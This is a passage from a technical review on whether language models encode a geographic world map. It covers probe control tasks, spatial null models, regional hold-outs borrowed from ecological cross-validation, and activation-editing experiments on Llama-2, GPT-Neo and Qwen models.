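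Controlling false positives makes real correlations harder to detect. On very smooth maps, eigenstrapping often missed real correlations because chance alone could produce equally strong ones. If a neuron fails such a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is unrelated to the variable.

### Spatial noise in economic history

Economists have used similar nulls to re-examine persistence studies, which link present conditions to events centuries ago and often report very strong statistical evidence. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly proposed judging a historical variable by whether it predicts the modern outcome better than synthetic noise with the same spatial structure.

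Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how easily spatial noise can be mistaken for a historical effect. They placed 250 imaginary towns in a square, generated two unrelated, spatially smooth variables, and regressed one on the other. The t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, exceeded 2 in absolute value in 38% of simulations and exceeded 4 in 8%. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, but the correct threshold for these data was 4.4.

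They then tested 30 published studies. For each continuous historical variable, they removed the broad spatial trend and fitted a model in which the covariance between places falls exponentially with distance. They drew many artificial variables from this model and ran the original regression on each. In half of the studies, at least 27% of the artificial variables had "significant" effects, instead of the expected 5%.

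Controlling for broad trends also changed many results. The p-value in a study linking European settler mortality to the quality of modern institutions rose from below 0.001 to 0.25. With flexible trends and more reliable standard errors, only 2 of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5% level. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove the other 28, because the data are too smooth to show whether those effects are real.

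### Why randomized maps still contain location

Like spatial adjustments, these methods suit claims about attributes but work poorly for claims about location. The reason here is that a randomized version of latitude is often just another coordinate.

If each place's position is represented by three coordinates on a sphere, rotating all the positions leaves them exactly as easy for a ridge regression probe to decode. Replacing the original targets *Y* with the rotated targets *YR*, where *R* is a rotation matrix, changes the probe's weights from *Ŵ* to *ŴR*. The predictions rotate along with the targets, so the total squared error is the same. This holds whether the model has a perfect map or only country labels.

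Eigenstrapping has the same limitation. The sine of latitude is one of the three longest waves on a sphere, and mixing those three produces the sine of latitude measured from a different pole. Moran randomization does little better on the four towns, because every possible combination of signs gives a map that correlates with the original at ±1 or ±0.89. Wagner and Dray found their method sensitive to linear trends.

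Randomizing the activations does not help either. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation of each of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 neurons with a random smooth function of location. Together, the 4,096 values for a town would identify its position, and a probe could predict the latitude of new towns almost perfectly. The random activations would contain more information about location than the real ones, so a lower probe score on the real activations would not show that the model lacks a map.

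A rotation test can still address the narrower question of whether a single neuron tracks latitude in particular. If places covered the globe evenly, a neuron whose activation rose steadily along an axis tilted 30 degrees from the polar axis would correlate at 0.87 with the sine of latitude. The p-value would be 0.13, because 13% of random axes lie at least as close to the polar axis. The test correctly gives little support to the claim that the neuron tracks latitude, even though the neuron clearly carries information about position.

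### Control tasks

Testing for a map requires a comparison that changes how places are arranged. Interpretability researchers already change the labels a probe learns to separate what a network represents from what the probe can memorise.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45, and the word kept that label in every sentence. The random labels had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe had to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

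A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

A control task for places has to assign random labels to something that training and test places share, such as their country, rather than to each name. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but Hewitt and Liang's version depends on the same words appearing in both training and test sentences. Most place names appear only once in a dataset, so no probe could predict random positions for the unseen names in the test set. Every probe trained on real positions would therefore outperform the control,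 just as smooth variables outperform shuffled ones.

Two recent studies of language models use similar controls, though neither study concerns places. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning will lead to success when transplanted. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning a state comes from. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they detected more than position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves the order within each sequence.

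Replacing "position in the reasoning" with "country" gives two controls for maps, and the work on smooth noise suggests a third. All three are proposals and have no results yet.

### A false world

The false-world design moves every country to the location of another. Brazil might go where Poland is, and Poland where Japan is, while each town keeps its position relative to the centre of its country. If μ_c is the centre of country *c* and π(*c*) the country whose location it takes, then

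$$y'_i = \mu_{\pi(c)} + (y_i - \mu_c) ,$$

with the offsets measured in kilometres, since degrees of longitude shrink towards the poles. The researcher trains a new probe on the false coordinates, tests it on unseen towns and repeats this for many random arrangements.

If the probe learns the false worlds as well as the real one, its R² is no evidence that the model arranges countries correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothetical model, with one independent direction per country, would produce this result. A model with a correct map could also produce it, because an activation has far more dimensions than there are countries, and the probe may be able to use them to assign any position to any country.

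*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection to control tasks in general. It reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on random word labels, and questions the assumption that such a score must come from the probe alone. Random word labels are easier to learn from a representation that identifies each word, just as a false world is easier to learn from one that identifies each country.

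Restricting the probe makes the comparison more informative. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the first principal component for four towns along a road explains 98% of the variance in their positions, but only 33% on average across all possible orderings of those positions. With all three components, a probe fits every ordering perfectly. The false-world test should therefore begin with a few principal components and add more. A model with a correct layout should show a large advantage for the real world at first, which shrinks as components are added. Independent country labels should show little advantage at any stage.

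Limiting the number of training places also restricts the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described given the representations, which gives better scores to patterns that a probe can learn from few examples. If the representations encode the real layout of the world, a probe should need fewer towns per country to learn it than to learn a false layout.

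Even a clear advantage for the real world has an alternative explanation. Suppose a model stores only country labels and confuses a tenth of each country's towns with those of a neighbour. These mistakes barely lower R² in the real world, where neighbours are close together, but they lower it to about 0.8 in a false world, where the two countries are usually far apart. The advantage would show that the model represents neighbouring countries similarly, but this could be because they share a language or vocabulary. Exchanging only countries with the same main language would remove much of this effect.

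### Shuffling places within countries

The false world leaves the arrangement of towns inside each country intact. A researcher can test that arrangement by keeping the countries in place and shuffling the coordinates of towns within each one. Overall R² would barely change, so the right measure is the within-country correlation, which averages zero after shuffling.

If the real coordinates did no better than the shuffled ones, the probe would have found no usable information about where towns lie within their countries, though the model might still hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. Barenholtz found correlations of 0.23 or more for Llama-2-7B. These would almost certainly pass this test, since chance correlations across thousands of test places should be a few hundredths at most.

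Passing this test would prove little, because the design destroys all spatial smoothness within countries, just as ordinary shuffling destroys it across the whole map. A model that encodes only each town's province would also pass. Moving whole provinces within a country, as in the province shuffle for Moran's *I*, is a stricter comparison.

A mirror-image version could separate province labels from a shared east-west direction. The researcher flips a random half of the countries east to west, each around its own centre, which preserves distances within every country. If the model stores separate province labels, a probe can learn each province's new position as easily as its old one. If the activations have a common direction for "further east", that direction is reversed for the flipped countries, and the within-country correlation should fall sharply. Equal performance on the real and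 flipped maps would count against a shared east-west axis, but not against the model having detailed knowledge of where towns are.

### Replacing latitude with a random smooth field

The last design keeps every place where it is and changes what the probe has to predict. The researcher simulates a random smooth field over the globe, like an invented temperature map, and uses its value at each town as the probe's target. The researcher should then compare how well the probe predicts latitude with how well it predicts many such fields.

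The null fields should be smooth enough that the share of their variance lying between countries matches latitude's, which is 96%. If a model has only country labels, that share is the highest R² a probe can reach, so country labels would predict the matched fields as well as they predict latitude.

If the probe predicts these random fields as accurately as it predicts latitude, then latitude is one of many smooth functions of location that a probe can build from the activations. This would be evidence against the model storing location mainly along north-south and east-west axes. The model could still have detailed spatial knowledge, because a code made up of many small local regions could locate towns very precisely and would also let a probe build any field that changes little within a region. If the probe predicted latitude clearly better than the random fields, that would favour either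 a few broad axes or some other property that changes steadily with latitude, such as climate.

Researchers can use rougher fields to measure how finely a model encodes location. They shorten the distance over which the field changes, for example from 3,000 kilometres to 1,000 and then 300, and compare the probe with the country-mean predictor each time. The country-mean predictor fails once the field varies mostly within countries. If the probe still predicts the field for unseen towns, it must be using information finer than the country, but that information could come from province names or local spelling instead of a map.

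## Testing probes on regions they have not seen

Researchers can also keep the true coordinates and change which places the probe trains on. In a regional hold-out, the probe trains on most of the world, then predicts the coordinates of places in a country or continent left out of training. If a model's activations use one set of coordinates everywhere, what the probe learns from Europe and Asia should help it locate places in Africa. If they contain only independent region labels, training on other regions gives the probe no information about where the missing region lies.

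### Why a random split is easy

The original world experiment trained the probe on a random 80% of the places, so a test place's nearest neighbour in the dataset is a training place four times out of five. The chance that its five nearest neighbours are all test places is 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. The probe can therefore locate a village in Devon from its similarity to Devon villages in the training set, without having to infer where Devon lies relative to the rest of the world.

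### Blocks, buffers and left-out groups

Ecologists have the same problem when they predict where species live. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews the alternatives to random splitting. An analyst can cut the map into contiguous blocks and hold out one block at a time. The analyst can also test one place at a time and create a buffer around it by dropping every training place within a chosen radius. If the data come in groups, such as countries, the analyst can hold out a whole group.

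Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes of 50×50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four smooth environmental variables. They trained a model on each landscape and took its average error on the other 99 as its true error. Random splits underestimated this error, while blocks and buffers came much closer. The model's errors were correlated over about 10 cells. A buffer of roughly that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger, presumably because cells near the edge of a block still have training cells next to them.

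They also warn that blocking can make a test measure extrapolation when the analyst wanted to measure interpolation. For example, if one block contains all the deserts in the data, the model has to predict for conditions absent from its training data.

### A dispute over forest maps

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of split can matter. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and predicted each square's forest biomass from satellite and environmental data. R² was 0.53 with random splits and 0.14 when they held out each of 44 geographic clusters in turn. With buffers between training and test squares, R² fell from 0.50 at zero distance to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and nearly zero beyond 100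 kilometres.

A second model, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues then found that the satellite and environmental data could predict a square's coordinates to within about 25 kilometres. The original model had apparently used its inputs to estimate roughly where a square was, and then predicted its biomass from that of nearby training squares.

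Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* with an experiment that treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 squares under each of three sampling designs and compared each method's error estimate with the real error over the whole map. Random splits gave nearly unbiased estimates when the samples were spread over the area but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Blocks and buffers overestimated the error under all three designs. Wadoux and colleagues argue that spatial cross-validation has two conflicting aims, since moving test points away from training points also forces the model to extrapolate. They recommend testing a map on a fresh random sample of the area.

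Both sides' results are compatible, because the right test depends on where the model will have to predict. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment with two more designs. In one, all training points lay outside the area to be mapped, and even spatial blocks were too optimistic. They describe interpolation and extrapolation as the ends of a continuum, and propose splits in which test points are about as far from the training points as the places where the model will be used. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) evaluates estimates of a model's accuracy and states that its findings are not expected to carry over to the accuracy of a finished map.

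The objection about map accuracy matters little here, because researchers use probes to explain what activations contain, not to draw maps. Linnenbrink and colleagues think that explanatory modelling probably needs splits that enforce extrapolation. However, the warning about pessimism applies more strongly to probes, because their target is location itself. A held-out block of forest usually has a biomass that also occurs elsewhere. But hardly any place outside the Americas lies between 40 and 130 degrees west, so a probe trained without the Americas has almost no examples of those longitudes.

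### Countries, states and boroughs

Gurnee and Tegmark held out each country, US state and New York borough in turn. They compared each region's proximity error when it was held out with its error under the usual random split. A place's proximity error is the share of predictions that land closer to its true location than its own prediction does, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | World, random / country held out | United States, random / state held out | New York, random / borough held out |
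|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.331 / 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.319 / 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 / 0.164 | 0.121 / 0.188 | 0.262 / 0.433 |

The 70B model's probe keeps 78% of its advantage over chance when a country is missing from its training data and 82% when a state is missing, but only 28% when a borough is missing. The two smaller models' probes keep about 16% when a borough is missing. Spelling may explain the drop in New York, where the letters of a place's name alone predict its location about as well as the best probe does. A probe cannot learn what the word "Bronx" in a name indicates if its training data includes no places in the Bronx.

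The country result looks much better, but chance is a weak baseline for it. If Austria is left out of the training data, a probe could place Austrian towns in Germany because both countries' towns appear in German-language contexts, and their proximity error would be low. The published figures are averages over regions, so small countries with many close neighbours count as much as Russia. An error of 0.164 is therefore evidence that a country's activations resemble those of nearby countries, but word associations would also produce that resemblance.

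Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed the held-out countries and states. Most were in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. They measured direction by the angle between the true and predicted centres. They took the result as further evidence that the probe memorises how to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. However, one angle per country is a coarse measure, because it describes where a country lies among the others but not whether its towns are in the right order.

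### Whole continents

Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn. Barenholtz fixed the transformers' layer at 19 in advance so that the held-out continent could not influence the choice. R² covers the predictions for all five continents together.

| Representation | R², random split (latitude / longitude) | R², continent held out |
|---|---|---|
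| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | −0.03 / −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

The article vectors cover a somewhat different set of places, so their scores are not exactly comparable. Even so, every representation's score falls below zero, and Llama-2-7B no longer has a clear lead.

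A negative R² sounds worse than it is. It means that the predictions are worse than the average coordinates of all places, but the probe could not have known that average, because a whole continent was missing from its training data. A fairer baseline ignores the activations and always guesses the average of the places that remain. If continent *g* has a share *p*_g of the places and its average coordinate differs from the world average by *d*_g, this constant guess scores

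$$R^2_{\text{constant}} = -\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} \sum_g p_g d_g^2 \left[\frac{1}{(1-p_g)^2} - 1\right],$$

which is never above zero. The shares are known: the Americas have 9,953 of the 32,603 places, for example. Rough average longitudes are 85° west for the Americas, 15° east for Europe, 20° east for Africa, 85° east for Asia and 145° east for Oceania. With a spread of about 25 degrees within each continent, the constant guess scores about −0.67 for longitude. A similar estimate for latitude gives about −0.33.

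By this estimate, Llama's −0.64 for longitude is about what a constant guess that ignores the activations would score, and its −0.22 for latitude is slightly better. The GloVe and Word2Vec probes score below the constant guess, so what they learned on other continents made their predictions worse.

The median errors for single continents support this reading. For places in the Americas, Llama's probe misses longitude by 152.5 degrees and Pythia's by 142.3, while the constant guess would miss by about 143. Asia is the main exception. Llama's probe misses Asian longitudes by 70.3 degrees, compared with roughly 91 for the constant guess, and Asian latitudes by only 6.5 degrees. With a random split, the Llama probe's median errors over all places are 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude.

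The result is strong evidence against the idea that a linear probe finds a single pair of latitude and longitude directions that works everywhere. It also weakens any argument for a world map that relies on probe accuracy under a random split. But Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and notes that larger ones may generalise better to continents left out of the probe's training data.

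### Hold-outs on newer models

Recent studies that hold out regions have mostly tested what models write, not what a probe can predict from their activations. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues trained three newer open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) on text from Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They tested the models on locations seen in training and on areas left out of it.

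The models recalled descriptions of familiar locations best when they received coordinates as ordinary text. In the missing areas they did better with a continuous encoding, a vector designed so that nearby locations have similar values. Testing only on familiar locations would therefore have led to the wrong choice of input for generalisation. Before this training, two of the three models described the locations less accurately than randomly chosen listings did, and Gemma was only slightly better than random.

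These results do not settle whether ordinary language models have a map. The continuous encoding supplies a spatial structure that text alone does not, and a model may encode Hollywood's location without being able to describe a pair of coordinates.

*Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) reports a similar limit in the opposite direction. A version of Mistral 7B trained to turn written descriptions of locations into coordinates placed 85% of its New York test cases within 10 kilometres, but transferred poorly between countries without local training data. Here too, poor transfer could mean that the model lacks knowledge of the new country or that it never learned to express that knowledge as coordinates.

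### How a probe can miss a map

A simple example shows how a probe can misplace a country even when the activations contain its position. Suppose a language model stores every country's correct latitude along one shared direction and also has an independent label for each country. Let *z*_c be the latitude of country *c*, measured in standard deviations from the average. The activation of any place in that country has the value *s* × *z*_c along the shared direction, where *s* is a constant, and the value 1 on the country's label.

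The probe can predict latitude from the shared direction, from the labels or from both. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so it divides the work between them. With many training places per country, it attributes to the shared direction a fraction

$$q = \frac{s^2 S}{1 + s^2 S}, \qquad S = \sum_c z_c^2 ,$$

of each country's latitude, and the labels supply the rest. On a random split, the two parts add up to nearly the right latitude. For a country missing from training, the label's weight is zero, and the prediction is only *q* × *z*_c.

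With 100 countries, *S* is 100. If *s* is 0.1, *q* is one half, so when a missing country lies 30 degrees north of the average, the probe places it 15 degrees north of the average. The probe gets the direction right but not the position, even though the activations contain the country's exact latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this pattern in their plots.

A failed hold-out is stronger evidence against a detailed map with common axes than against a coarse map of countries. If the shared direction also encodes where each town lies within its country, country labels cannot explain those differences, so the probe has to give the shared direction more weight. With thousands of training towns and a mild penalty, *q* would approach 1 and the probe would place held-out countries close to their true positions.

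Other features can push predictions in the wrong direction. A probe trained without the Americas learns to associate English, Spanish and Portuguese with locations mainly in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. It could then place a town in Ohio between Britain and Australia, even if another part of the activation correctly encodes the town's location.

### Comparing layouts inside the missing region

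Researchers can tell a missing map from a failed conversion by checking how the probe places towns relative to one another inside the held-out region. R² for that region alone is the wrong measure, because it divides the squared errors by the small variance within the region. If a country's towns have a standard deviation of 2 degrees of latitude and the probe places every town exactly 6 degrees too far south, R² is 1 − 36/4 = −8, even though the layout is perfect. A probe that puts every town at the country's true centre gets a higher score, 0, despite recovering none of the layout.

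Procrustes alignment removes this problem. It shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points until it fits another as closely as possible, so that only a difference in shape remains. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses it to compare patterns derived from language models with patterns derived from human ratings. For places, let *X* contain the true positions in kilometres on a local flat map and *Y* the positions the probe predicts. The alignment solves

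$$\min_{\rho,\,R,\,\gamma} \; \|X - (\rho\, Y R + \mathbf{1}\gamma^\top)\|^2 ,$$

where ρ is the scale, *R* the rotation and γ the shift. The general method also allows mirror images, but a test for maps should forbid them, since a mirrored France has Brest in the east.

The researcher should fit the alignment on some of the region's towns and score it on the others, because alignment slightly improves the fit of even meaningless points. A fitted rotation near zero means that north and east in the held-out region correspond to the directions the probe learned elsewhere. A large rotation means that the region has an internal layout but its axes do not match those of the rest of the world.

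| What the activations contain | Where a held-out country lands | Its towns after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent country labels | near the average of the training places | no order |
| Vocabulary shared with neighbouring countries | near those neighbours | order only where vocabulary varies within the country |
| Common axes for countries and towns | in the right direction, perhaps too close to the average | correct order |
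| A separate set of axes for each country | anywhere | no order, unless a new probe trains on some of the towns |

A probe trained elsewhere can miss a local map completely, as in the last row. Training a new probe on a few dozen towns in the region would reveal the map, but this requires local coordinates. The second row matters for choosing countries. In Belgium, for example, Dutch is the main language in the north and French in the south, so language alone would put many towns in the right order from north to south.

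Neither the country nor the continent hold-outs include an alignment of this kind. Anyone with the saved predictions could compute one without rerunning a language model.

A simpler check is to compare the distance between the predicted positions with the true distance for every pair of towns in the region, or to count how often the probe correctly identifies which town is further north. The distances must be calculated from the predicted positions, because a linear probe trained to predict distance directly can fail even when the model has a good map. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained such a probe on the activations for both places, and R² was only 0.20, although a linear probe could recover the places' coordinates. A perfect map could score just as badly, because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. If places are spread evenly over a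 square, the best linear prediction from the two positions is the same average distance for every pair.

### Graded buffers and surrounded regions

A researcher can widen the buffer around each test place step by step, as Ploton and colleagues did for forests, instead of removing a whole continent at once. If the activations contain only country labels, the error should jump once the buffer covers a place's whole country, whereas if they encode places along common axes, it should rise slowly. Llama-2-7B has a median error of 758 kilometres even on a random split, so the buffers would have to extend well beyond 1,000 kilometres to be informative. Running the same test on static word vectors would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from vocabulary that spans several countries.

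It also matters whether training places surround the held-out region. Barenholtz illustrates this with time instead of space, using probes that predict when historical figures died. He splits the figures into five equal groups by year of death and holds out each group in turn.

| Years of death held out | Position | Llama-2-7B, median error | GloVe, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | edge | 509 years | 644 years |
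| 1151 to 1385 | surrounded | 133 years | 174 years |
| 1386 to 1599 | surrounded | 108 years | 156 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | surrounded | 97 years | 183 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | edge | 337 years | 398 years |

The earliest group covers some 2,000 years, so large errors there are expected. The latest covers about as many years as each of the middle groups, yet Llama's error on it is two and a half to three and a half times as large as on those groups. The median error over all figures is 101 years with a random split, so holding out a middle group raises the error fairly little. Holding out the ends of a scale could also partly explain the failure on continents, since the Americas and Oceania lie at the edges of the longitude scale.

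A spatial version could hold out areas of equal size in the middle and at the edge of one continent. Suppose a probe trains on Europe without Switzerland. It can place Zurich correctly by interpolating between places in France, Germany and Italy. If the Iberian Peninsula is missing instead, no weighted average of the remaining European places lies near Lisbon. To place Lisbon south-west of Bordeaux, the probe has to extrapolate along some direction in the activations, beyond its training range. Climate vocabulary could provide part of such a direction because it changes steadily towards the south, so a correct east-west position for Lisbon would be stronger evidence of a world map than a correct north-south position.

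## Testing whether the model uses a map

Even if a probe correctly located places on an unseen continent, that would not show that the model uses the location information in its activations. Suppose a model's activations record a town's climate and main language, and later layers use these to predict text about the weather or the local newspapers. A probe could estimate latitude fairly well from the climate and language, even though no layer computes or uses latitude.

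An intervention can directly test whether the model uses a suspected encoding of location. A researcher runs a prompt up to some layer, changes that encoding in the activation, and runs the remaining layers. If the model uses the encoding, its answers should change as geography predicts. For example, after an edit that moves a town north, the model should describe it as colder, closer to northern cities and further from southern ones.

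### Choosing what to change

A probe's weights may give the wrong direction for editing an activation. Suppose one number in the activation is latitude plus a disturbance, such as an effect of the length of the town's name, and another number is the disturbance alone. The best probe for latitude subtracts the second number from the first, so pushing the activation along the probe's weights raises the first and lowers the second. But two towns that differ only in latitude differ only in the first number, so the edit should change only that one. Subtracting the average activation of southern towns from that of northern towns gives the right direction here, because the disturbance averages out.

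Any large enough edit changes a model's answers, so a successful edit needs controls. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes two. One replaces the edit with a random direction of the same length, which had much less effect in all four models tested. The other applies the same edit to inputs about a different concept, whose answers should stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main method scored 0.56 for the intended changes but made 21% of the correct answers about the other concepts wrong.

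### Neurons that follow location

To test whether the Llama-2 models use the map, Gurnee and Tegmark searched them for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that takes in the activation through one set of weights and adds to it through another. They found some neurons that track the locations of cities, natural features and buildings alike. Because the neurons were trained only on next-word prediction, they considered this very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features.

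Gurnee and Tegmark's clearest intervention was on a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they show. They also plotted nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

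For space, their only intervention was to set one neuron at a time to zero. They then ran the model on Wikipedia text and listed the ten passages where its next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten passages are about climate, and in seven the next token is a code for a tropical climate type. In the worst case, the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of its former value. For another neuron, the next token is "Europe" in five passages and "Western" or "Southern" in two more.

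A label for the tropics would explain most of the first list, and a label for Europe would explain most of the second. The lists also show only the ten most extreme passages, and the paper gives no comparable list for a randomly chosen neuron. Steering would be more informative. If raising the first neuron's value step by step on a town's name moved the predicted climate from tropical through temperate to polar, that would show the neuron carries a graded quantity that the model uses, though the quantity could still be climate rather than latitude.

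### Pushing cities towards other coordinates

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues edited the representation of location in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained probes to predict coordinates, then changed a city's activation in small steps that brought the probe's prediction closer to a chosen target.

In the first experiment, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving activations towards the city's true coordinates improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random noise made no difference. This is weak evidence that the model uses a map, because the edit itself supplies the true location. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the added information can reach the last layer, where the classifier can use it, even if no layer in between does.

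They also pushed Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. Country labels alone would produce the same pattern. In a model with one independent direction per country, a linear probe's weights are roughly the countries' average coordinates. A step towards the target then changes the label of country *c* in proportion to

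$$\text{lat}_c \times \Delta\text{lat} + \text{lon}_c \times \Delta\text{lon},$$

where Δlat and Δlon are the intended changes, here about −70 and −198 degrees. In thousands, this gives roughly +15 for Argentina, +12 for Brazil, −23 for China and −30 for Japan. It also gives +17 for the United States, which is further west than Argentina. A model that looked up the new position on a map should favour Argentina over the United States, so the ranking of the countries that gain is more informative than the fact that South America gains.

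The second experiment measured GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district and continued "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12, so later layers had to carry any effect to the end of the prompt. Accuracy rose by only 0.0018 after 80 steps towards the true coordinates, but fell by about 0.5, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

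They suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, which would explain the tiny gain. The collapse could simply be the result of damage to the activation. With a squared-error probe, each step away from the target increases the error and therefore the size of the next step, so the activation can end up far outside its normal range. The paper doesn't describe a control for this experiment that uses an equally large random edit. Every correct answer is also the name of a country, so scrambling a country label would have had the same effect.

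### Patching "near"

De Sabbata and colleagues studied distance rather than position in Gemma 2 2B. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. One prompt gives the name of a British place followed by "is a place located near the city of", and the model supplies the next word. The other prompt replaces "near" with a distance and the word "from". They tested 20 distances between five and a thousand miles, for 249 places with more than 50,000 inhabitants.

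They copied activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer the predicted words came to those for "near". The effect was strongest in the early layers at the end of the number, such as at "hundred" in "two hundred miles". The effect was also larger for long distances, except for "a hundred" and "a thousand" miles, which people may often mean less literally.

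The results are preliminary, and the researchers acknowledge a mismatch in the design, since "near" is one token and every distance takes at least two. A country label could not produce the effect, because every place is in the United Kingdom. But the effect doesn't require a map either, because overwriting the number makes the prompt resemble the "near" prompt in any model that distinguishes the two phrases, even one that doesn't represent where the places are. The measure compares lists of predicted words without checking whether the cities named lie at the stated distance. A researcher could check this by averaging the predicted cities' true distances, weighted by their probabilities, and testing whether the average rises as the stated distance increases from "five miles" to "two hundred miles".

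### Moving a place within its country

A sharper test moves a place while its country stays the same. None of these three studies did this. The researcher first estimates how activations change with position inside countries:

$$a_i = \alpha_{c(i)} + U s_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation for town *i*, α is the average activation of its country, and *s*ᵢ is the town's position in kilometres east and north of the country's centre. The two columns of *U* contain the average change in activation per kilometre east and per kilometre north. This regression predicts activations from positions, the reverse of a probe, so it avoids the problem with probe weights. To move a town from *s* to *s*′, the researcher adds *U*(*s*′ − *s*) to its activation and asks the model about distances and neighbours.

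Suppose the edit moves Toulouse 300 kilometres due north, to a rural area near Limoges.

| Distance from Toulouse to | True position | New position | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 590 km | 290 km | −300 km |
| Marseille | 320 km | 460 km | +140 km |
| Bordeaux | 210 km | 230 km | +20 km |

General damage to the activation is unlikely to shorten one distance, lengthen another and leave the third almost unchanged. The researcher can regress the change in the model's answers on the expected change across many towns. A slope of 1 means the answers change by the expected amount on average, and a slope of 0 means their change is unrelated to the expected one. Limoges should also become a likely answer to a question about cities near Toulouse, while answers about Toulouse's country, language and size should not change.

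No well-known town should occupy the new position. Otherwise the edit might turn Toulouse into a copy of another city, and the model could answer from memorised facts about that city. Estimating *U* without French towns would test whether the axes are common to all countries. Replacing the country averages α with province averages would keep differences between provinces out of the edit.

A failed test would be harder to interpret. The distance from Toulouse to Paris appears in many texts, so a model may recall it as a fact even if it also has a map. It would be better to use pairs of small towns whose distance has probably never been written down, provided the unedited model can estimate those distances.

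### Invented places

In real text, a town's location is linked to its language, name and history. Researchers can break these links by inventing a world. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* scatters 1,024 places at random over a 100-by-100-kilometre square. Each name is a single new token, so its spelling carries no information, and the places have no countries, populations or local vocabulary.

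Xia, Chen and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on sentences that state the distance and compass bearing between two places. They used 80% of the pairs for training, and on the rest the model's average error was 0.11% for distances and 0.79% for bearings. A nonlinear probe trained on nine tenths of the places located the others to within 1.2 kilometres on average, with an R² of 1.00 for both coordinates. Before the model's further training, the probe's R² was about zero or slightly negative.

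Because the split is random, near and distant pairs are equally likely to appear in a training sentence. How often a pair is mentioned together is therefore unrelated to distance, as it was in the equal-frequency texts on which Avery and colleagues' word vectors failed. The model must have learned the layout from what the sentences state.

A later training stage provides evidence, without an intervention, that the model uses its map. The researchers trained the model on shortest routes along named roads, leaving 200 places out of every route. When they asked for routes between those places, the suggested routes began an average of 5.3 kilometres from the correct starting point, compared with 49.3 kilometres for a model that had not learned the distances and bearings. The direction from start to finish was also nearly right. The model had learned about these 200 places only from sentences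 about distance and bearing, so it had carried their positions over to a different task. But none of the routes exactly matched the shortest one.

The model's knowledge of the roads was also fragile. When the researchers replaced one road in a correct route with another, the model's next choice of road was valid only 12% of the time. They did not examine how the model uses the layout internally.

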